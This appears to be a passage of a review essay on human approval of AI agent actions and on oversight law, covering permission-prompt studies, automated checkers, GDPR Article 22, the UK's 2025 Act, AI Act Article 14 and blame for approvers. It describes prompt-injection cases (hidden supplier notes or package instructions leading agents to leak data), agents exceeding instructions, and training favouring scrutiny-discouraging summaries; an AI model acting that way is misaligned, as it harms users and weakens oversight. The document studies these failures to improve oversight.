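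The "ask" rules explain why setting rules in advance did little to help, but not why the group with rules did worse. That group approved 67% of the unrequested actions it was prompted about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Selection could explain some of that gap, since people who chose "never" no longer saw the actions they objected to most. But it can't explain why 60% of all unrequested actions ran in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group without, because those figures include the actions blocked automatically. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but the experiment did not test this.

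Yan recruited some of the people in the rules group later, without random assignment. In the original randomised sample, where only 16 people had set rules, the gap was larger, at 25 points. Rules reduced permission prompts from 18 to about 11, but people did not reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included. People with rules felt about as much in control as the others, although they had stopped fewer unwanted actions.

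### Describing the consequence

A harmless-looking action can complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives no reason to refuse.

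Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of such a prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. The first briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones to state the action's consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the instruction.

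| Version | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Safe requests approved, of 120 | Discrimination | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 37 points | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 47 points | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 55 points | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 62 points | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

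Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave people a good reason to stay alert. Spending 33 seconds on each request would also be hard to sustain in ordinary use, because 1,000 permission prompts would take more than nine hours.

Hossain and colleagues also assumed in the experiment that the consequence statements were correct. In a separate test without people, their software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence to judge the other 6. A missed violation could leave the reviewer with a wrongly reassuring statement, and they call for research on whether people would notice the error.

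### Choosing when to ask

Asking after every step wastes time, but asking only at the end means that one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a mathematical model to find the best moments in between, and then tested it on 48 people. If the time each kind of work takes is the same at every step, the model is

T(i, j) = c + P·V(j) + Σ Pₘ[(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

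T is the expected time to finish the task if the person last confirmed step i and the agent next asks for confirmation at step j. Each confirmation takes the person c seconds. P is the chance that the agent has made no mistake since step i, and Pₘ is the chance that its first mistake came at step m. If there was a mistake, the person checks the steps one by one to find it, which takes d seconds per step, and the agent redoes the work from there, which takes r seconds per step. V is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. The software works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the j that minimizes T.

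In the model of the shopping task, the agent had an assumed 0.875 probability of getting each of eight steps right. It would finish without a mistake only about a third of the time (0.875⁸ = 0.34), so checking partway through was worthwhile.

Participants supervised a simulated agent that made mistakes copied from real ones. They finished in an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. The extra checks made the task about 29% faster when the mistake came early, but about 4.5% slower when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

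The experiment shows that a few well-timed checks can be better than one at the end. The model calls for approval less often than a system that requires it for every step, but the experiment did not include such a system, so it doesn't show that a programmer who answers hundreds of permission prompts would do better with fewer.

Most participants thought the extra checks helped prevent harmful errors, but the researchers measured time and preferences, not harm prevented. The model also assumes that a person who checks will always recognise a mistake, and that every step before a confirmed one is correct. But in Zhou and colleagues' pilot study, people missed an existing mistake in 5 of 40 runs. If someone confirms a step that is already wrong, the model rules out the earlier steps, and the person later looks for the mistake in the wrong place.

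The model considers only time, so it also schedules checks less often as the agent becomes more accurate, whether the next step adds food to a basket or deletes a database. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

### Leaving routine approvals to automated checks

Anthropic's case for its automated checker assumes that people can't keep paying attention to routine permission prompts, however well they understand the risk. The best evidence for this case is the planted-command test, in which the checker blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. The checker's block rate also stayed the same no matter how long the session lasted.

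Once the checker is running, asking a person about every remaining action adds little. Suppose 5 of 1,000 actions are dangerous and each would destroy eight hours of work. If the checker blocks 89% of them, as it did in that test, about 0.55 dangerous actions remain. If people catch 5% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, each permission prompt saves an average of 0.8 seconds of lost work, which is less time than it takes to read the prompt. A person who caught every remaining dangerous action would save about 16 seconds per prompt.

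The checker's most worrying errors are about what the user wanted. In an earlier test described by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. There is a good case for asking the user, who knows what the request meant, although Yan's participants also knew what they had requested and still approved many actions that went beyond it.

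Attackers could also exploit actions that look routine. Willison (2026) imagines a third-party package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running its tests, using a command that secretly steals data. He doubts that any automated check could stop this, and a person reading the command would probably approve it too. He therefore wants to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage whether a person or an automated check approves the action.

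### Saving people for risky or uncertain actions

If dangerous actions did a hundred times as much harm, a person who caught them all would save about 26 minutes per prompt. This is the best argument for keeping human review of high-impact actions, which Anthropic still recommends. This argument depends on the assumption that people's attention is limited but can recover, so they will look carefully if the software seldom interrupts them and the decision matters.

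Some evidence supports this. A 33-second review is practical for ten actions a day but not for hundreds, and Hossain and colleagues' participants made better decisions when they had more to read. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, though often for reasons other than safety. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care about whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. These two concerns suggest a way to choose which actions need review.

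Yan's third group provides a more direct test, and the result is discouraging. An AI model let 8 of the 18 actions run and referred the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the person. Yan told these 44 people that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, while the group that saw every action blocked 59.6%. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. A longer session might have given a different result, because 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

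Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases in which their software lacks evidence. In their test, the software reported a lack of evidence for 6 of 120 violations and 2 of 120 legitimate actions. At those rates, if 5 of 1,000 actions were violations, a person would receive about 17 uncertain cases, with only about a one in four chance that they included a violation. Reviewing all 17 at 33 seconds each would take less than ten minutes. Keeping the reviewer attentive is the harder problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention gives good reason to doubt that someone who almost always finds nothing wrong would keep looking.

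### Protecting the person's own reasoning

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. People stop practising the work and lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least prepared when something unusual goes wrong, and they review even the few important actions that reach them poorly. This is a position paper without a new experiment.

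Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and train it accordingly. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The risk is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't measure how often it happens.

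Their remedies apply both to the software and to the organisation using it. The software could ask people to record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, or to name the assumption behind an approval. Employers could require breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding people for volume, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

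The strongest objection is that better tools would be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are part of the answer, but say no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or no longer understands the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results partly support them, because a better display made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

The evidence that people lose skills is less consistent. After the Polish endoscopists began using AI, they found fewer adenomas when working without it, but the chat workers who had followed the most suggestions seemed to do better during outages. Many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command early in a session, before the study could have weakened their skills.

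Making people think first has also had mixed results. The trainee teachers who answered before seeing a recommendation coped better with misleading ones. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which such methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three of these methods did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

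Nobody could write down a considered view before each of several hundred permission prompts a day, so these remedies depend on automated checks to reduce the number. The remaining reviews could include planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues also propose. An employer could see whether each reviewer still catches them, and give a break or retraining to anyone who doesn't. Planted errors would also make errors more frequent, which might help reviewers stay alert. But they are a form of workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who expects to be punished for missing one could refuse too many actions.

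## Law and responsibility when a person approves

European law treats decisions made by software alone differently from those made by a human, so a company may keep a person approving an AI system's decisions even if that person catches few mistakes. A lender that lets software alone reject applicants takes on duties that it can sometimes avoid by having an employee click "reject". Courts and regulators therefore have to decide when that click counts as a human decision.

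### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decisions about people. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, it applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

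The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder for firms to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule. Until then, it had seemed easy to do so by having one firm produce the assessment and an employee of another act on it. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had rejected an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA, which said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

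The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding behind this, that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court was also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), the Court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

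After this ruling, a decision may still count as automated even if a person approves it at the end. But the Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and its evidence was close to a measure of how often decisions matched the scores, which can reflect agreement as well as influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of the same people without seeing the scores, the scores may have changed as few as 5 decisions. If they would have refused only 40, the scores changed at least 55. A bank that wants to show its staff judge for themselves would need to know how many applicants they would refuse without the scores, which it could estimate by hiding the scores in a random sample of cases.

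Article 22 covers only decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to a coding agent's request to run tests. It could well apply when an agent sorts job applications and asks a manager to approve 50 rejections with one click.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their creditworthiness). The Act doesn't define how much thought makes involvement meaningful, but a minister can specify cases that do or don't count.

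LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns against treating review as a formality and calls for competent reviewers who step in early enough to make a difference. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on its updated guidance in March 2026.

The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A permission prompt would pass that test even if the person always approved without reading. "Meaningful involvement" must therefore require more than a working "No" button. The Act does not require it, but one sensible measure would be discrimination, meaning the reviewer's ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones. A reviewer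 who approves both equally often adds nothing to the decision.

The Act also loosened the restrictions on decisions made by software alone. The old rule banned such decisions when they were significant, with exceptions. The new one keeps that restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation may use software alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that this removed an existing right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement.

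These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so this part of the Act doesn't require an organisation to offer them if it can show that its reviewer was meaningfully involved. A token reviewer could therefore leave an applicant worse off than no reviewer. The applicant gets no real human judgement and may also lose the guaranteed right to contest the decision, unless they can prove that the review was a sham. Most of the evidence for that, such as how long the reviewer spent on each case, is in the organisation's records.

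### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of "high-risk" systems rather than individual decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must also enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it.

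Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement addresses the right problem, but awareness is a weak remedy if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, training does not prevent the bias. An employer can also penalise workers for using their formal power to override the system.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control. If each person misses half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. But both people check the same match, so a close resemblance may fool them both.

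None of this applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Kind of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency-call triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
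| Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The same regulation softened the duty to train staff. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

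Many live assistants will never come under Article 14, because Annex III has no entry for ordinary customer service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give one example that closely resembles the software in Copenhagen and Seattle. An assistant that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition is high-risk, even though it only helps the call-taker. Software that transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it doesn't classify the call. The distinction is workable, but a wrong transcript can also mislead a dispatcher. The guidelines were still open to change when they appeared in May.

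### Prompts about a worker's tone and a customer's

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, has prohibited AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces or education, except for medical or safety reasons. The German regulator's list of examples, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, includes call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger. An assistant that analyses a worker's voice and tells them they sound irritated would therefore be illegal in the EU.

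The same software may analyse the customer. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that the European Commission's guidelines exclude tracking customers' emotions from the ban. Such software is still high-risk. The Commission's *Biometrics* examples include software that uses a customer's vocal tone, pitch and volume to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. Article 14 will apply to new systems of this kind from December 2027. Since a call contains both voices, an employer who uses such a system has to make sure that it doesn't assess the worker as well.

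Some prompts are harder to classify. According to CMS, the guidelines also exclude emotions inferred from written text, because text is not biometric data. That exclusion covers typed chats, but it is less clear whether it covers software that transcribes a worker's speech and then judges the mood of the words. Software that tells a worker to slow down because they are speaking too fast probably infers no emotion. The Commission similarly says that merely observing a smile is not emotion recognition. If the software used speaking speed to label the worker as stressed, the ban would probably apply.

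Employers may also want to use such prompts for coaching. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines allow this for personal training if nobody shares the data with human resources staff. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Article itself makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so an employer who relies on the training exception takes a risk.

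### Elish on who takes the blame

These rules assume that a person who can override a machine has some control over the result. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people are often blamed without having had that control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it.

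Her argument starts from how automation divides control. Engineers decide what a system does and what its display shows, managers decide how many people supervise it and how much they practise, and the operator acts last, often with little time. But investigators and journalists look for someone who did something wrong just before the accident, and that is usually the operator. The earlier choices are harder to see and involve many people, so they attract less blame.

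Elish examined the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. She also examined the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. In both cases the operators or pilots made serious mistakes that other people's decisions had made more likely.

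Operators can be partly at fault and still receive more than their share of the blame, so Elish's argument doesn't require excusing the Air France pilots entirely. They held the nose up while the aircraft warned them that it was stalling, and a better response might have saved everyone on board.

Employers are often legally liable for their workers' negligence, so the company may pay the damages, but the worker can still lose their job, licence or reputation. The mock jurors' verdicts on radiologists suggest that people may also blame a worker for ignoring a correct prompt, so both following and ignoring a prompt carry risk for the worker.

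The argument applies to AI agents. If an opaque command such as "python3 setup.py" deletes a database, the log will still show that the user approved the command.

### Green on rules that ask too much

Ben Green criticised the rules themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Some emphasise the person's freedom to override the software, as Article 14 does. Others require meaningful human involvement, which is now the UK's test.

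Green argues that all three policies depend on oversight that people mostly can't provide. An agency can comply with a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a person who changes nothing. Letting people override the machine helps only if they do so in the right cases, and in many experiments they rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. Policies that require meaningful human involvement usually rely on training or explanations, which do not reliably fix this.

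The second part of the argument is that the rules can lead officials to approve software they would otherwise consider too inaccurate or unfair, because they believe a person will catch the errors. The person's presence makes the system look safer than it is, and shifts responsibility from the agency and its supplier to front-line staff. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the score's maker kept the method secret. The court reasoned partly that judges would not rely on the score alone, and it required written warnings about the score's limits.

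Green's first claim is too strong if it means that human reviewers never help. Penda's clinicians and Ting Yan's participants showed some ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, though few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. This variation supports a narrower claim, that nobody can assume a reviewer will be effective without testing it. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to assess, because confirming it would require knowing which systems officials would have rejected if no human reviewer had been available.

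Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public review. This could block useful software. Swedish dispatchers chose the right patient somewhat more often with a machine's help, and waiting for proof that they could catch its mistakes might have deprived patients of that benefit. Green could answer that the Swedish trial is the kind of evidence an agency should have to produce. Article 14 might allow regulators to ask for such evidence, because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively".

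### A wrong prompt on an emergency call

Defenders of human approval can accept much of this and still want a named person to approve. Somebody must answer for the decision, or the agency and the supplier can each say the other's system made it. A person can explain what they knew, consider a fact the software could not record, and change the outcome. People may also take more care when they know they will have to justify a decision.

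Suppose a woman in an EU city calls for an ambulance because her father feels sick and dizzy. A live AI assistant prompts the dispatcher to refer the call to a nurse line. The dispatcher accepts the prompt after four seconds, and the father waits 25 minutes for a nurse to ring back. He is having a heart attack and suffers lasting damage.

Whether the dispatcher is responsible depends largely on what they heard. If the daughter said that the pain had spread to her father's arm, and the transcript missed it, the dispatcher had information the software lacked and a good reason to reject the prompt. It is then fair to hold them partly responsible, provided that refusing was practical. If she mentioned only that he had felt sick since dinner, nothing in the call contradicted the prompt. The dispatcher may have done what any careful colleague would, and blaming them would fit Elish's description.

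Holding the dispatcher to account may do little to prevent another case. Suppose the service has 30 dispatchers and the software wrongly recommends the nurse line 40 times a year. The dispatchers stop 10 of the wrong recommendations and let 30 through, an average of one each. Dismissing this dispatcher would prevent nothing if the replacement were equally good, and about one mistake a year if the replacement caught every wrong recommendation. If managers set a stricter threshold that halved the wrong recommendations to 20, and dispatchers still stopped a quarter, only 15 would get through. More ambulances would go to people who didn't need them, but whether to accept that is for the managers to decide, not the dispatcher.

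The right of appeal helps less here than after a loan refusal, which a lender can reconsider, because no review can restore the 25 minutes the father lost. His family can still seek an explanation and compensation. If dispatchers nearly always followed these prompts, the family could argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the software had in effect made the decision. The service would have reason to reply that its dispatcher had exercised real judgement. That reply might protect the service under Article 22, but it would also put the blame on the dispatcher.

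It helps the family to have a named approver to question, but that person may know nothing about the cause. The dispatcher can't say why the threshold was so low or how many other callers the software had misjudged. The service could name a manager who answers for choices such as the threshold, and keep the score, the threshold and the outcomes of similar calls with the recording. If it keeps only the dispatcher's name and the time of the click, investigators are likely to look no further than the dispatcher.
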